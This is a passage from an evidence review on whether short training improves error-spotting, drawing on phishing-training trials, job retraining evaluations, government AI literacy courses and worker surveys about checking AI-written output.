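In one trial, training did not reduce clicks on simulated phishing emails, even though most employees assigned to it completed it. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports the trial, which covered 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. One group watched videos and took a quiz, another also practised on sample emails, and a third got no training. About 89% of the employees assigned to training completed it. Each employee then got one simulated phishing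 email within three months, and 10.5% of the trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained ones. Practice on sample emails made no reliable difference.

This tests the lessons more directly than Ho and colleagues could, though a person can complete a video without watching it closely. The result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The firm had to train nearly everyone, which left only 462 employees in the untrained group. With so few, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points, which is all Ho and colleagues found. There were also signs that training reduced clicks on the hardest emails and increased them on easier ones. A larger trial should test this, since the hardest emails are the most dangerous.

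In a more encouraging result, the University of South Florida (2025) reports that employees recognised scams better when everyone, including those who had not clicked, got a follow-up message explaining the test. They stayed alert for months, and the message did not have to arrive at the moment of the mistake. This is a reason for an office that plants errors in AI letters to show all its clerks what the errors were, including the clerks who caught them.

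The design of a lesson may matter too. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed records of 17 simulated emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this, they estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

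Lessons that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase, while those that marked the clues in the email made it slightly worse. However, everybody who clicked saw a lesson, so there is no way to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking and coming to no harm. The university also didn't assign the lessons at random. The findings are therefore weaker evidence than a trial would provide, though they are a good source of ideas for trials.

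Companies that sell the training dispute the gloomy conclusion. Proofpoint, which supplied the lessons for the hospital trial, argues in *Training Efficacy* that learning science would predict these results, because people forget most of what they learn within a month and learn little from watching videos. It recommends interactive lessons within a day of the mistake, but not immediately, so that embarrassment doesn't interfere with learning. The Swiss trial gives some support for a delay, because lessons the next morning worked as well as immediate ones.

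But forgetting doesn't explain why employees who had taken the annual course within the past month did no better than the rest. Proofpoint also attributes the 1.7-point gain to the annual course, although the embedded lessons produced it. And it treats the 19% figure as an effect of interactive training, without mentioning that the people who finished the training may already have differed from those who didn't.

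In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual course, recalls a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. The speaker argued that training doesn't work, but about 90% of the audience raised their hands when asked who thought it did. The people in that audience know their own organisations well, but few organisations keep an untrained group for comparison, so they would find it hard to tell whether good results came from the course or from a run of easy emails.

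### Why laboratory studies looked better

Early laboratory studies had found large benefits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory reported that people given embedded training made better decisions than people sent ordinary security notices. The trained people still remembered the lessons a week later and did not wrongly reject more genuine messages. The researchers found similar gains at a Portuguese company, but Ho and colleagues point out that early workplace studies compared people with their own earlier results, not with an untrained group.

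Laboratory volunteers also pay much more attention to a lesson than employees do. In one study that Ho and colleagues describe, volunteers spent 15 minutes on training that a busy employee might have closed in ten seconds. Many of the laboratory studies then asked people to sort emails into real and fake, so participants knew some were fake. At work, the hard part may be suspecting that an email is fake, especially since fakes are rare and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

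The laboratory studies may therefore have correctly measured whether people can learn to recognise a fake when asked to look for one. Researchers still use this design. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a pilot in which 51 students either had 30 minutes to learn from one of two training systems or got no training, then immediately took a 25-question quiz. The quiz can show whether the students learned the material, but not whether they would use it when they were busy.

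In the studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, quiz scores improved straight after training, but four to five months later they were no better than before it. One study found that the improvement had gone after a month. Staff who are trained once a year may therefore remember the lesson for only one to five months of the year.

The workplace trials mostly counted clicks on fake emails rather than how many genuine emails people wrongly ignored, so a fall in clicks may partly reflect suspicion of all email. Lain and colleagues' first trial provides some information on this, because employees could report suspicious emails with a button. About 68% of the reports were right, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as right, but the trial did not test whether lessons changed their accuracy.

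### Tips on spotting false news

Studies of false news more often measure both kinds of mistake. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), Guess and colleagues tested a short list of tips modelled on a campaign that had reached people in 14 countries. People who read the tips rated both false and mainstream headlines as less accurate, but the drop was larger for false ones. This widened the gap between the two ratings by 26.5% in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated Indian one.

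The tips thus made people more suspicious of everything, and also somewhat better at telling true from false. The practical effect may be smaller than the percentages suggest, because they measure how much a gap between average ratings grew, not the share of false headlines that people caught. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* (2024) reports a less useful result, as its title shows, but also notes that the gains from such tips in political news seem to last for several weeks.

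Longer or livelier training does not always work better. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that an online game meant to prepare people for false news helped them tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

Most people may not need to be taught how to tell true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that, when asked, people rated true news as much more accurate than false news. It suggests working on motivation and attention instead of teaching this skill. That matches what the Swiss employees said about phishing. However, fact-checkers had already exposed the false stories in these studies, and such stories may be easier to spot than a wrong benefit rule.

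### From emails to AI drafts

Checking an AI draft is in some ways easier than catching a phishing email. Criminals design phishing emails to deceive the reader and can change them once people learn the signs, whereas an AI's error, such as a wrong deadline, is usually not meant to deceive. A phishing email also only has to fool someone long enough for one click. A benefits clerk who must approve a letter has to read it anyway and knows that checking is part of the job, so the clerk might take a lesson on checking more seriously than hospital staff took a lesson on email. But if the office judges clerks by how many letters they clear, checking could become a secondary goal for them too.

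The clerk's task is harder in other ways. A phishing email usually contains clues that anyone can learn to check, such as a link to the wrong address, but a letter that applies the wrong benefit rule may contain none. Even a reminder that worked perfectly would therefore help mainly with errors the clerk already knows how to find.

An organisation can also cope when many employees miss a phishing email. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between eight and 25 of them would report it, the first probably within five minutes. The company could then block the email for everyone else. But an AI-written letter usually has one checker, and if that person misses a mistake, nobody else in the office is likely to catch it before the letter reaches the claimant.

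One habit from the phishing studies should carry over well. Caputo and colleagues interviewed people who had never clicked on a phishing link, and many of them were not especially good at spotting fakes. When an email said that someone had changed their timecard, they ignored the link and went to the timecard website themselves. The clerk can similarly take every deadline from the case file, whether or not the letter looks suspicious.

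An office could also copy the method of the phishing trials by planting a few wrong letters among the clerks' ordinary work, stopping them before they reached a claimant, and comparing trained clerks with untrained ones over several months. It would need to count false alarms as well as errors caught, and give both groups equally difficult errors.

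## Evaluations of job retraining programmes

The phishing lessons took minutes, and few people read them to the end. Job retraining programmes last far longer, and economists have evaluated hundreds of them. Those evaluations measure whether trainees find work and how much they earn, but not whether they can spot errors. They therefore offer only indirect evidence about checking, through how quickly, cheaply and widely adults can learn new job skills when someone else pays.

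### Small gains on average

David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, reviewed the evidence in August 2026. According to Anthropic, which published the review, they combined 56 randomised American studies and also looked at European experiments. On average, the offer of a training place raised a person's chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Each place cost about $13,000. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and employment, gives slightly lower averages from the same report, at about two points and $800.

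These averages cover everyone offered a place, including people who turned it down or dropped out. If, hypothetically, only half had attended, the effect on those who did would have been about twice as large. A government deciding whether to pay for places still needs the average for everyone offered one, because it can't make people finish.

A gain of $1,000 a year would have to last 13 years to match the cost. Roodman and Massenkoff estimate that the government recovers more than half of its spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and that programmes roughly break even overall. The average programme makes little difference to most participants' lives. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

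Anthropic has an interest in how governments respond to AI, though a finding that the most popular response would fall short does not make an AI company look good. Anthropic's model Claude Opus extracted the programmes' features and results from the studies, so the review relies on AI output that itself needs checking.

According to Work Shift, the trainees were mostly young or low-income jobseekers, and the courses took six months on average. The courses trained people for jobs such as nursing aide, welder or IT support technician. The review left out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational courses in high schools. Leung and Pei (2023), who studied unemployed workers in Ohio, also point out that evaluations of training programmes cover only one narrow route to new skills. Small average gains from these programmes therefore don't mean that adults are bad at learning.

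Large public programmes have done no better than average. Work Shift reports that an evaluation of Job Corps, the US federal training programme for young people, found essentially no effect. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, the AI policy researcher Julian Jacobs describes a ten-year evaluation, published in 2019, of the main federal programme for adults. It found that intensive one-to-one career counselling improved employment and earnings, but the training did not. A British evidence review, What Works Growth's *Employment training* (2016), found positive but modest effects.

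### Why the gains take years to appear

Results depend heavily on when participants are followed up. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of programmes for jobseekers around the world. About half the estimates concerned training, and the rest covered job-search help, subsidised jobs and mixtures of these.

| Time since the programme ended | Typical effect on employment | Share of all estimates |
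|---|---|---|
| Up to a year | 1 to 3 points | About half |
| One to two years | 3 to 5 points | 35% |
| More than two years | 5 to 12 points | 16% |

An effect of 5 to 12 percentage points is substantial. For comparison, American men with a two- or three-year community college degree were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a job than men who stopped at high school.

The gains from training and from subsidised jobs in private firms grew over time. Help with job search had about the same effect early and late, and subsidised public jobs had little effect at any point, or even a negative one.

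The delay probably occurs mainly because people on a course are not looking for work, or are looking less hard. Suppose two clerks lose their jobs in January. One starts applying at once and begins a new job in May at $3,000 a month. The other takes a six-month course, starts applying in July and begins work in November at $3,300. In September the course looks like a failure because only the untrained clerk has a job, but a year later it looks like a success because the trained clerk earns more. However, the trained clerk gave up six months' pay, or $18,000, and will need five years to earn it back at an extra $300 a month.

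Card and colleagues count time from the end of the programme, so their comparison leaves out the months of training. The untrained clerk still has a head start, because when the trained clerk begins to look for work, the untrained one has been looking for six months and may have found a job.

Jacobs describes a 2012 evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. For two years after their layoff, participants were less likely to have a job than similar non-participants, possibly because training kept them from taking work sooner. Even after four years, they earned slightly less, so delaying work to train does not guarantee higher earnings later.

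Starting again in a new field also takes time. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) cites earlier research in which displaced workers who entered a new industry often took a pay cut before their earnings gradually grew. A newly trained welder gets faster and learns which employers pay well, and a better first job can lead to a better second one. Job-search help teaches no new skill that could grow in this way, which is consistent with its effects staying flat over time.

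Some of the rise may come from the mix of studies. Only 16% of the estimates cover effects beyond two years, and they don't all concern the same programmes as the early ones. Researchers may be keener to follow up a programme that started well. The evidence is mostly European, with 57 of the 857 estimates from the United States, so the large long-run gains may not apply to American courses. These gains are also larger than Roodman and Massenkoff's average, partly because many of these evaluations measure the effect on participants rather than on everyone offered training.

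### Sector programmes

A few programmes do much better than the average. Sector programmes work with employers in one high-demand industry and place their trainees in jobs there. Work Shift reports that a few of these have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, and that Roodman and Massenkoff single out the providers Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas.

The earnings gains can last. Results for America (2026), a non-profit that promotes evidence-based policy, cites a randomised trial in which Project QUEST participants earned $54,280 more than the control group over 14 years. That is about $3,900 a year, less than the headline range but around four times the average gain from ordinary programmes.

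These courses are not always longer or more expensive. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, reports that Per Scholas trains people for technology jobs in 15 weeks for about $8,000 each. It also compares Per Scholas graduates' average first-year earnings of $48,000 with a median of about $35,000 for adults in the main federal programme. That comparison is weak because it sets an average against a median and leaves out Per Scholas trainees who did not graduate. The randomised trials are much better evidence.

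Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* summarises how the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues explain the success of some programmes: the programmes train people for well-paid industries, teach skills that trainees can certify and use with other employers, and help them past barriers that keep women and people of colour out of such jobs. By contrast, Jacobs cites research by David Deming and colleagues suggesting that about 40% of trainees in the main federal programme prepare for low-wage support jobs. Nursing assistants, for example, earn less than $25,000 a year even if they were taught well.

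Part of the gain from retraining comes from which job people get, not from how much they learned. Someone who already had the skills but no certificate might gain as much as someone who learned everything on the course. A benefits clerk who takes a course on checking AI and stays in the same job can benefit only from what they learn.

Successful programmes also screen volunteers intensively, using interviews and tests. Researchers generally assign people at random after the screening, so both groups consist of applicants who passed, and the trials fairly measure the effect on people like them. An employer that puts its whole workforce through the same course without screening should expect less from it.

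Attempts to copy sector programmes have often failed. Work Shift, drawing on the review, gives one reason: an organisation may need years to build relationships with employers and learn to track which skills they want. In WorkAdvance, a trial with four providers, the gains closely tracked each provider's experience in running such programmes, and Per Scholas, the most experienced, had the largest and most consistent effects. AEI's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* recommends writing down what makes a programme work, copying it faithfully and giving it stable funding. That seems sensible, though it assumes that somebody knows which parts of the programme matter.

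### Workers in jobs that AI could do

Most of these trials took place before language models entered offices. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied people whose previous jobs were highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could perform many of the tasks, whether or not it had already taken them over. The study used records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which funds most federal training in the United States.

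Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with similar workers who had received only help with job search. In a revised version covering 1.9 million periods of training from 2012 to 2024, they estimate that training raised the quarterly earnings of workers from jobs highly exposed to AI by about $900 before 2020 and $2,900 in 2022–2024. Workers from less exposed jobs gained a lot throughout. The growing gains of exposed workers came mainly from moves into less exposed jobs, and to a lesser extent from courses that taught them to work alongside AI.

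The first version, from August 2025, covered 1.6 million periods of training up to 2023 and reported somewhat different results. Exposed workers gained an average of $1,470 a quarter. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive job gained about $1,040, or 29% less than exposed workers who trained for more general skills. Hyman and colleagues noted that the gains came mostly from the latest years, when employers were short of staff, and suggested that a certificate helps more when firms have to consider people they would normally turn down.

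A gain of $2,900 a quarter is $11,600 a year, more than ten times the average in the randomised trials. Even the pre-2020 figure comes to $3,600 a year. The strong job market may explain some of the difference, but so may the way trainees were selected. Caseworkers decided who could enrol, rather than assigning workers at random, and they may have chosen people who were more likely to do well anyway. Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with people who had similar earnings and backgrounds, but they couldn't account for differences in determination.

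The first version's analysis also left out most of the records. Only 22% of the training periods had complete occupation codes, and Hyman and colleagues kept only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme. That left about 108,000 matched cases. This excluded anyone still out of work after the course, so the $1,470 is a difference in pay between people with jobs and doesn't measure whether training helped anyone find one.

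Jacobs and Canedy reached a gloomier conclusion using records from the same federal system, covering about 23 million completed periods of participation in WIOA between 2017 and 2023. Among participants whose records included the necessary job information, 27% had returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Most of those who changed occupation moved into work that was about as routine as before. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that the programme helps some vulnerable people recover their wages but rarely makes them less exposed to automation.

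The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only about 5% of Jacobs and Canedy's participants received any retraining, while the rest got lighter help such as job-search advice. That advice is unlikely to move many people into jobs that require new skills, such as from warehouse work into nursing. Hyman and colleagues looked at people who did train. It may well be that few people move into less exposed work, but those who do gain a lot.

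They also measured exposure differently. Jacobs and Canedy used routine task intensity, meaning how much of a job consists of repetitive steps that ordinary software or machines can handle. They chose it because AI had hardly affected the job market before 2023. By this measure, a warehouse packer who becomes a marketing assistant has moved to a less exposed job, although language models can do much more of the new job than of the old one.

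Neither study settles what retraining does for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Jacobs and Canedy could compare participants who trained with those who got lighter help, but they had no control group outside WIOA, so some of the wage gains may be recovery that would have happened anyway. Their index of success also required wage and occupation data from before and after the programme. Only 22,972 records had these data in a random 10% sample, which should contain about 2.3 million records. They found the highest success rates in programmes led by employers, especially apprenticeships, which agrees with the evidence on sector programmes. But employers choose their apprentices, so the high rates may partly reflect who was chosen.

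A more important disagreement is about whether retraining helps more in a weak or a strong job market. Card and colleagues found larger gains for programmes that ran during recessions, especially short programmes. In the first version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues instead found the largest gains when workers were scarce. If AI displaced many people at once, they would be looking for work in a weak market. Retraining would help most then if Card and colleagues are right, but their evidence comes from ordinary recessions, after which the old kinds of jobs came back.

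In Hyman and colleagues' results, workers gained most by moving out of jobs that AI could do, whereas a checker stays in such a job. Courses in AI-related skills are more relevant to checking, but they contributed less to the gains. Higher pay after such a course also doesn't show that anybody became better at catching AI errors such as a wrong deadline.

### Ten million places

At $13,000 each, ten million training places would cost $130 billion. Jacobs and Canedy put current spending on WIOA training vouchers at about $500 million a year for 200,000 people. At that rate, training ten million people would take 50 years.

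If the average effects held across ten million people, employment would rise by two to three percentage points. That would put 200,000 to 300,000 more people in work, at a cost of $430,000 to $650,000 each. The cost per job makes the programme look worse than it is, because many trainees who would have found work anyway would earn more. Extra earnings across all trainees would total about $10 billion a year. The government would also recover more than half of its spending, reducing the net cost to below $65 billion.

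The average effects might not hold in larger programmes, though. *What Works at Scale?* examined recent trials of training programmes and found that most were small, took place in large cities and used samples that did not represent the people a larger programme would serve. Card and colleagues point out that the trials also compare trainees only with a control group, so they don't measure effects on everyone else. If a city has 500 vacancies for IT technicians, a course with 50 trainees can place them all, but a course with 5,000 can place at most 500, some of whom will take jobs that other applicants would have got.

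Giving all ten million people the 15-week Per Scholas course would cost about $80 billion at its current price. It would also require about ten million suitable vacancies and thousands of experienced organisers, which money can't produce quickly.

A brief AI course costs far less than a job retraining programme. If an hour of an employee's time cost $40 (an assumed figure), a 20-hour course would take up $800 of working time per person, or $8 billion for ten million employees, plus the price of the course. A two-hour course would take up only $80 of working time per person. The low cost makes short courses attractive to employers and governments because even a small benefit could justify it, but it does not make a benefit likely.

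### From a new job to the same desk

These modest gains don't show that brief training can't improve checking, because retraining programmes face more obstacles. Trainees must learn a new trade, find an employer who wants it, and beat applicants who may have years of experience. If they fail at any of these steps, their pay doesn't rise, even if the teaching was excellent. The benefits clerk already has the job, needs to learn one addition to it, and loses a few days of work at most, so there is no six-month gap in earnings to make up.

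The clerk also keeps their knowledge of the subject, which matters most. In the medical experiments, experience with the subject usually reduced the harm from wrong AI advice, and a clerk with 20 years' service has that experience when checking letters. Someone who retrains for a different field can no longer use much of theirs. A laid-off bookkeeper who becomes a benefits clerk may be excellent with figures but not know that the travel deduction depends on the client's age. A course in the benefit rules would probably improve that person's checking more than a course in AI.

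The comparison is too hopeful in other respects. A 15-week course at 40 hours a week is 600 hours, 30 times as long as the longest brief training. The best programmes choose their trainees, teach a whole trade and depend on employers who will stop hiring their graduates if they do poor work. A general AI course for all staff usually has none of these features. If six months of training raises employment by two or three percentage points, a two-hour course needs a very specific aim to have much effect.

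Earnings are also an unreliable measure of skill. A certificate can raise pay just by impressing employers, and a real skill may not raise pay if no employer wants it. A clerk who becomes much better at catching wrong deadlines may earn the same as before, because the benefit goes to the claimants, so an evaluation based only on pay would count the course as a failure.

Gains from retraining took time to appear, whereas several benefits of short lessons in the image-detection and phishing studies faded within weeks or months. Practice is a plausible reason. A new welder welds every day and can see a bad joint, but an employee who has taken a phishing course may not meet a convincing fake for weeks. The clerk checks letters every day but seldom learns which errors got through. If the office told clerks about those errors, their skill might keep growing after the course, as a welder's does.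 Without that feedback, daily practice could just as easily make them faster at approving letters without making them better at finding errors.

An evaluation of a checking course should therefore test people more than once, say straight after the course, after three months and after a year. It should also test the course again in each new office. The sector programmes that failed elsewhere had worked in their original setting, often with staff who had spent years learning what local employers needed. A checking course might likewise depend on a trainer who knows the office's benefit rules and has read hundreds of its AI drafts, and another office that bought only the slides would not have that trainer.

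## Current AI training schemes, and what workers do

Few offices could find a trainer who has read hundreds of the office's own AI drafts, and no government could find enough such trainers for a whole workforce. Governments have instead backed short general courses that people take online or by phone. Technology companies have written many of these courses.

In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor published an AI literacy framework, voluntary guidance for anyone designing a course. A month later it launched its own course, which arrives by text message and takes ten minutes a day for a week, according to the department's announcement, *US Department of Labor launches ‘Make America AI-Ready’ initiative*.

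The British scheme, AI Skills Boost, is more ambitious. According to the UK government's *Free AI training for all* (2026), it aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce, and its shortest courses take under 20 minutes. The longest take nine hours, according to McCann's *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers* (2026). People earn a badge by completing a course that covers the six skills in Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026).

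| Scheme | Length | Target | Content on writing prompts | Content on checking output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Not set | Not set | One of five areas | One of five areas |
| US text-message course | About 70 minutes | No number set | Two of seven lessons | One of seven lessons |
| UK AI Skills Boost | Under 20 minutes to nine hours | 10 million workers by 2030 | One of six skills | Part of one of six skills |

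The framework, the text-message course and the British benchmark all mention checking, but none requires a trainee to find a mistake in an AI output. The results published so far include course totals and favourable comments, but not how many errors trainees caught.

### Seventy minutes by text message

The American framework sensibly advises workers to check AI outputs by comparing them with trusted sources, looking for missing steps and faulty logic, and applying their own expertise. About seven of its 25 example topics concern checking, including one on confident but wrong answers and one on staying accountable for the result.

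The framework also recommends that trainees practise on tasks from their own jobs, get feedback as they go and draw on what they know about the subject, all of which fits the experimental evidence. But the framework is voluntary, so course providers can ignore any of this. Providers are also expected to check whether trainees are gaining practical skills, but the framework doesn't suggest how to measure those skills.

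The department's own course fits some of that advice into 70 minutes. *Make America AI Ready* (Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues) reproduces all seven lessons. The sixth gives learners a checklist for judging whether an answer is accurate, complete, relevant and sound. Learners check completeness by comparing the answer with their prompt. That wouldn't help a benefits clerk who requested a letter but failed to mention a second allowance in the prompt, because the letter could match the prompt and still leave the allowance out. The lesson also teaches learners to look for strange hands in AI images, a clue that becomes less useful as image generators improve.

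The course has 20 quiz questions and a poll. About seven of the questions concern AI mistakes or the need to check, and Castleman and colleagues praise the course for making this message clear. But no question has the learner look for the error in an AI output. In one, a chatbot has recommended a Mexican restaurant that is now a nail salon, and the learner has to say why. The question already states the error, and one of the wrong answers is that the chatbot is "personally trolling you". In another, the learner chooses between sharing a professional-sounding answer at once, checking the facts first and giving up on AI, and can pick the right option without being able to check anything.

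Castleman and colleagues also submitted right and wrong answers, and the course gave much the same feedback on both. Learners who misunderstand something may therefore never find out.

In the exercise closest to real practice, learners ask a chatbot for the best restaurants in their area and then check its suggestions. The topic is a good choice because most people know something about their own neighbourhood, but that familiarity may lead them to overestimate how well they would check an answer about an unfamiliar benefit rule.

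The course also contradicts itself. The last lesson tells people never to share medical records or full income details with an AI tool, but earlier lessons encourage them to enter their monthly expenses and medical symptoms. Castleman and colleagues think a human reviewer should have caught this. They also ran parts of the course through an AI-writing detector, which classed them as entirely AI-generated, though they put little weight on that result. If AI did write the course, its reviewers missed an internal contradiction, the easiest kind of error to catch.

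A week after the launch, the department said the course was already producing positive results, citing "tremendous positive feedback" as evidence, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL's AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*. The Estonian students who read a four-minute text about ChatGPT also felt better informed, but they were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

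### Ten million badges

The British benchmark includes checking in a skill called "analysing information using AI tools", which covers checking outputs for accuracy, spotting errors, and recognising patterns and trends. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), written by Skills England's chair, mentions AI dashboards and data trends in its summary of the benchmark, but not spotting errors. A course could apparently spend most of its time for this skill on reading charts.

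That time may be very short. If a 20-minute course gave all six skills equal time, each would get a little over three minutes, less than the Estonian students spent on their text. Skills England nevertheless presents the badge to employers as a sign that its holder can use basic AI tools safely and well. A badge shows that somebody completed a course, and an office manager who treats it as proof of skill may supervise its holder too little.

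It is also unclear how many people have learned anything. The UK government reported in January 2026 that the programme had delivered a million courses since the previous June, based on self-reported figures from 11 companies. The total counts courses rather than people, so someone who took five short courses could be counted five times. *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’* (Patel, 2026) reports that it also includes the companies' own employees. The government declined to give a breakdown by course or company, citing commercial sensitivity.

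That breakdown would be useful because "completed" can be defined loosely. Patel recalls that a similar government site, launched in 2020, counted some people as completing a course after they had looked at a page for three minutes. In the hospital phishing trial, employees completed only about a quarter of their lessons, so a loose definition could make a large difference to the count.

### Courses from companies

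Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon provide courses for the British scheme, and all four sell AI tools. They want people to use AI well but have less reason to teach them when not to use it. When Adobe (2026) joined, it cited job seekers' demand for AI skills and the money that better digital skills could add to the economy. Sue Pember of HOLEX, an adult education network, told Patel that the site could become a marketing tool for expensive courses. About 60% of the site's more than 590 courses charged a fee, although nearly all of those from the largest technology companies were free.

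The companies mostly describe their training by its size. In the government's announcement, Microsoft's UK chief executive says the company has trained more than 1.5 million people in Britain in AI, but doesn't say how long the training took or what people could do afterwards. Barclays says it has given 100,000 employees access to AI. Knowing whether training works matters more at this scale, since a course that made 1.5 million people slightly too suspicious of correct outputs would waste a lot of time.

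Training that an employer builds for its own staff looks more promising. Slater (2026), in *AI skills at work*, describes an organisation that introduced an AI tool for complex regulatory submissions and built its training around that tool. Staff learned to interpret and validate the tool's outputs on real projects, with continuing help from the supplier. Research on transfer suggests that this should work better than a general course, because the lesson and the job are nearly the same. Slater reports that the training produced immediate practical value. A test with planted errors would show whether it also made the staff better checkers.

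In June 2026 the UK government published a guide for employers with six principles for AI training: it should be practical, reachable, integrated, modular, expandable and sustainable. These are reasonable aims for planning a course, but the guide doesn't push employers to test whether trainees get better at finding errors, and a course could meet all six principles without improving that skill.

### What European law requires

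The European Union's AI Act makes AI literacy a legal duty for "deployers". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a deployer, which includes any public authority that uses an AI system under its own authority. A benefits office in an EU country would therefore count as one.

As originally passed, Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* required deployers and the companies that supply AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They had to take account of what their staff already knew and of the people the system would affect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, relaxed this duty. Employers must still take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that each person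 reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. (AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomed the decision to keep the duty, which is good for anyone who provides AI courses.)

The change may be smaller than it sounds, since "to their best extent" was never a guarantee. The duty concerns measures rather than results, so an office could apparently meet it with a course that left its clerks no better at catching wrong deadlines.

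Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them properly. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically (which the article calls "automation bias"), and disregard or override that output. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems with certain sensitive uses, such as judging who is eligible for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A tool that only drafts a clerk's letters might not count as high-risk.

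Making workers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. Skitka's students had the bias explained to them just before they flew and still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The power to override the system may matter more, but a clerk must notice that something is wrong before using it.

### What workers say about checking

The largest survey on the subject is a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees had used AI output at work without evaluating it, and that 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. KPMG sells advice on adopting and governing AI, so it benefits if employers worry about these problems. The university's involvement and the sample size make the study more credible than most of the others.

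Still, "have used" covers both someone who skipped one check last year and someone who never checks. The résumé company Resume Now surveyed more than 1,000 employed Americans for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*, and 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The two results are compatible, because a person who reviews nine outputs in ten has still used some without evaluating them.

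Workers appear much more careful in other surveys. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of some 400 engineering professionals and students said they verified AI outputs before relying on them. Engineers may be more careful than other people, but Omni Calculator, which sponsored the survey, publishes online calculators and gains if people doubt AI's arithmetic. The students in the sample may also have little at stake when an answer is wrong.

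*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a later Resume Now survey in which 97% of workers said they relied on human judgement first. This question asked whether people turn first to themselves and their colleagues or to AI, so the result does not necessarily contradict the company's earlier finding. Someone can trust a colleague over a chatbot in general and still send out a chatbot's letter unread when busy.

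Two TechRadar reports from October 2026 are even harder to reconcile. The first is headlined *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (Cawley, 2026). Ten days later, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that barely any workers were verifying the information AI gave them. If both are right, they must describe different workers or different kinds of checking. An employer who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about its own staff.

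Workers' confidence is also hard to interpret. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports that a survey by the software company WalkMe found employees had largely stopped faking AI expertise. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, suggests that this reflects unearned confidence rather than progress. (WalkMe sells software that guides employees through other programs, so it benefits if employers doubt their staff's skills.) The British government cites research in which only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work, and hopes its courses will make workers more confident. Neither finding shows whether confident workers are better at catching mistakes.

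### Why these answers say little about skill

Workers' survey answers about whether they check AI output are weak evidence of skill, even when they are honest. Suppose two clerks both say that they always review AI-written letters. One reads each letter for tone and spelling, while the other compares every date with the case file. Only the second will catch a wrong deadline that the letter repeats throughout.

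People also cannot report mistakes they never noticed. In the Melbourne study, 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI, but others may have made just as many without finding out. A good course could therefore increase the share of workers who report mistakes, because more of them would notice their mistakes. An employer who judged the course by that share would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

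Memory is unreliable too, as the simulator experiments with pilots showed. Many respondents also know they are supposed to check, so they may exaggerate how often they do.

Surveys are more useful for finding out what people believe. In a survey by Connext Global (2026), only 17% of American adults considered workplace AI reliable without human oversight. Connext is an outsourcing company that sells human labour, so it has an interest in that result. If the figure is roughly right, most workers already accept the main lesson of the text-message course, that AI makes mistakes and somebody has to check, so repeating it may change little.

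### Failures that reached the public

Some mistakes have become public because an outsider found them. *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace* (Howell, 2026) describes a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, in which an academic at the University of Sydney found invented references and footnotes. Howell says Deloitte lost up to A$300,000 in fees and suffered considerable embarrassment.

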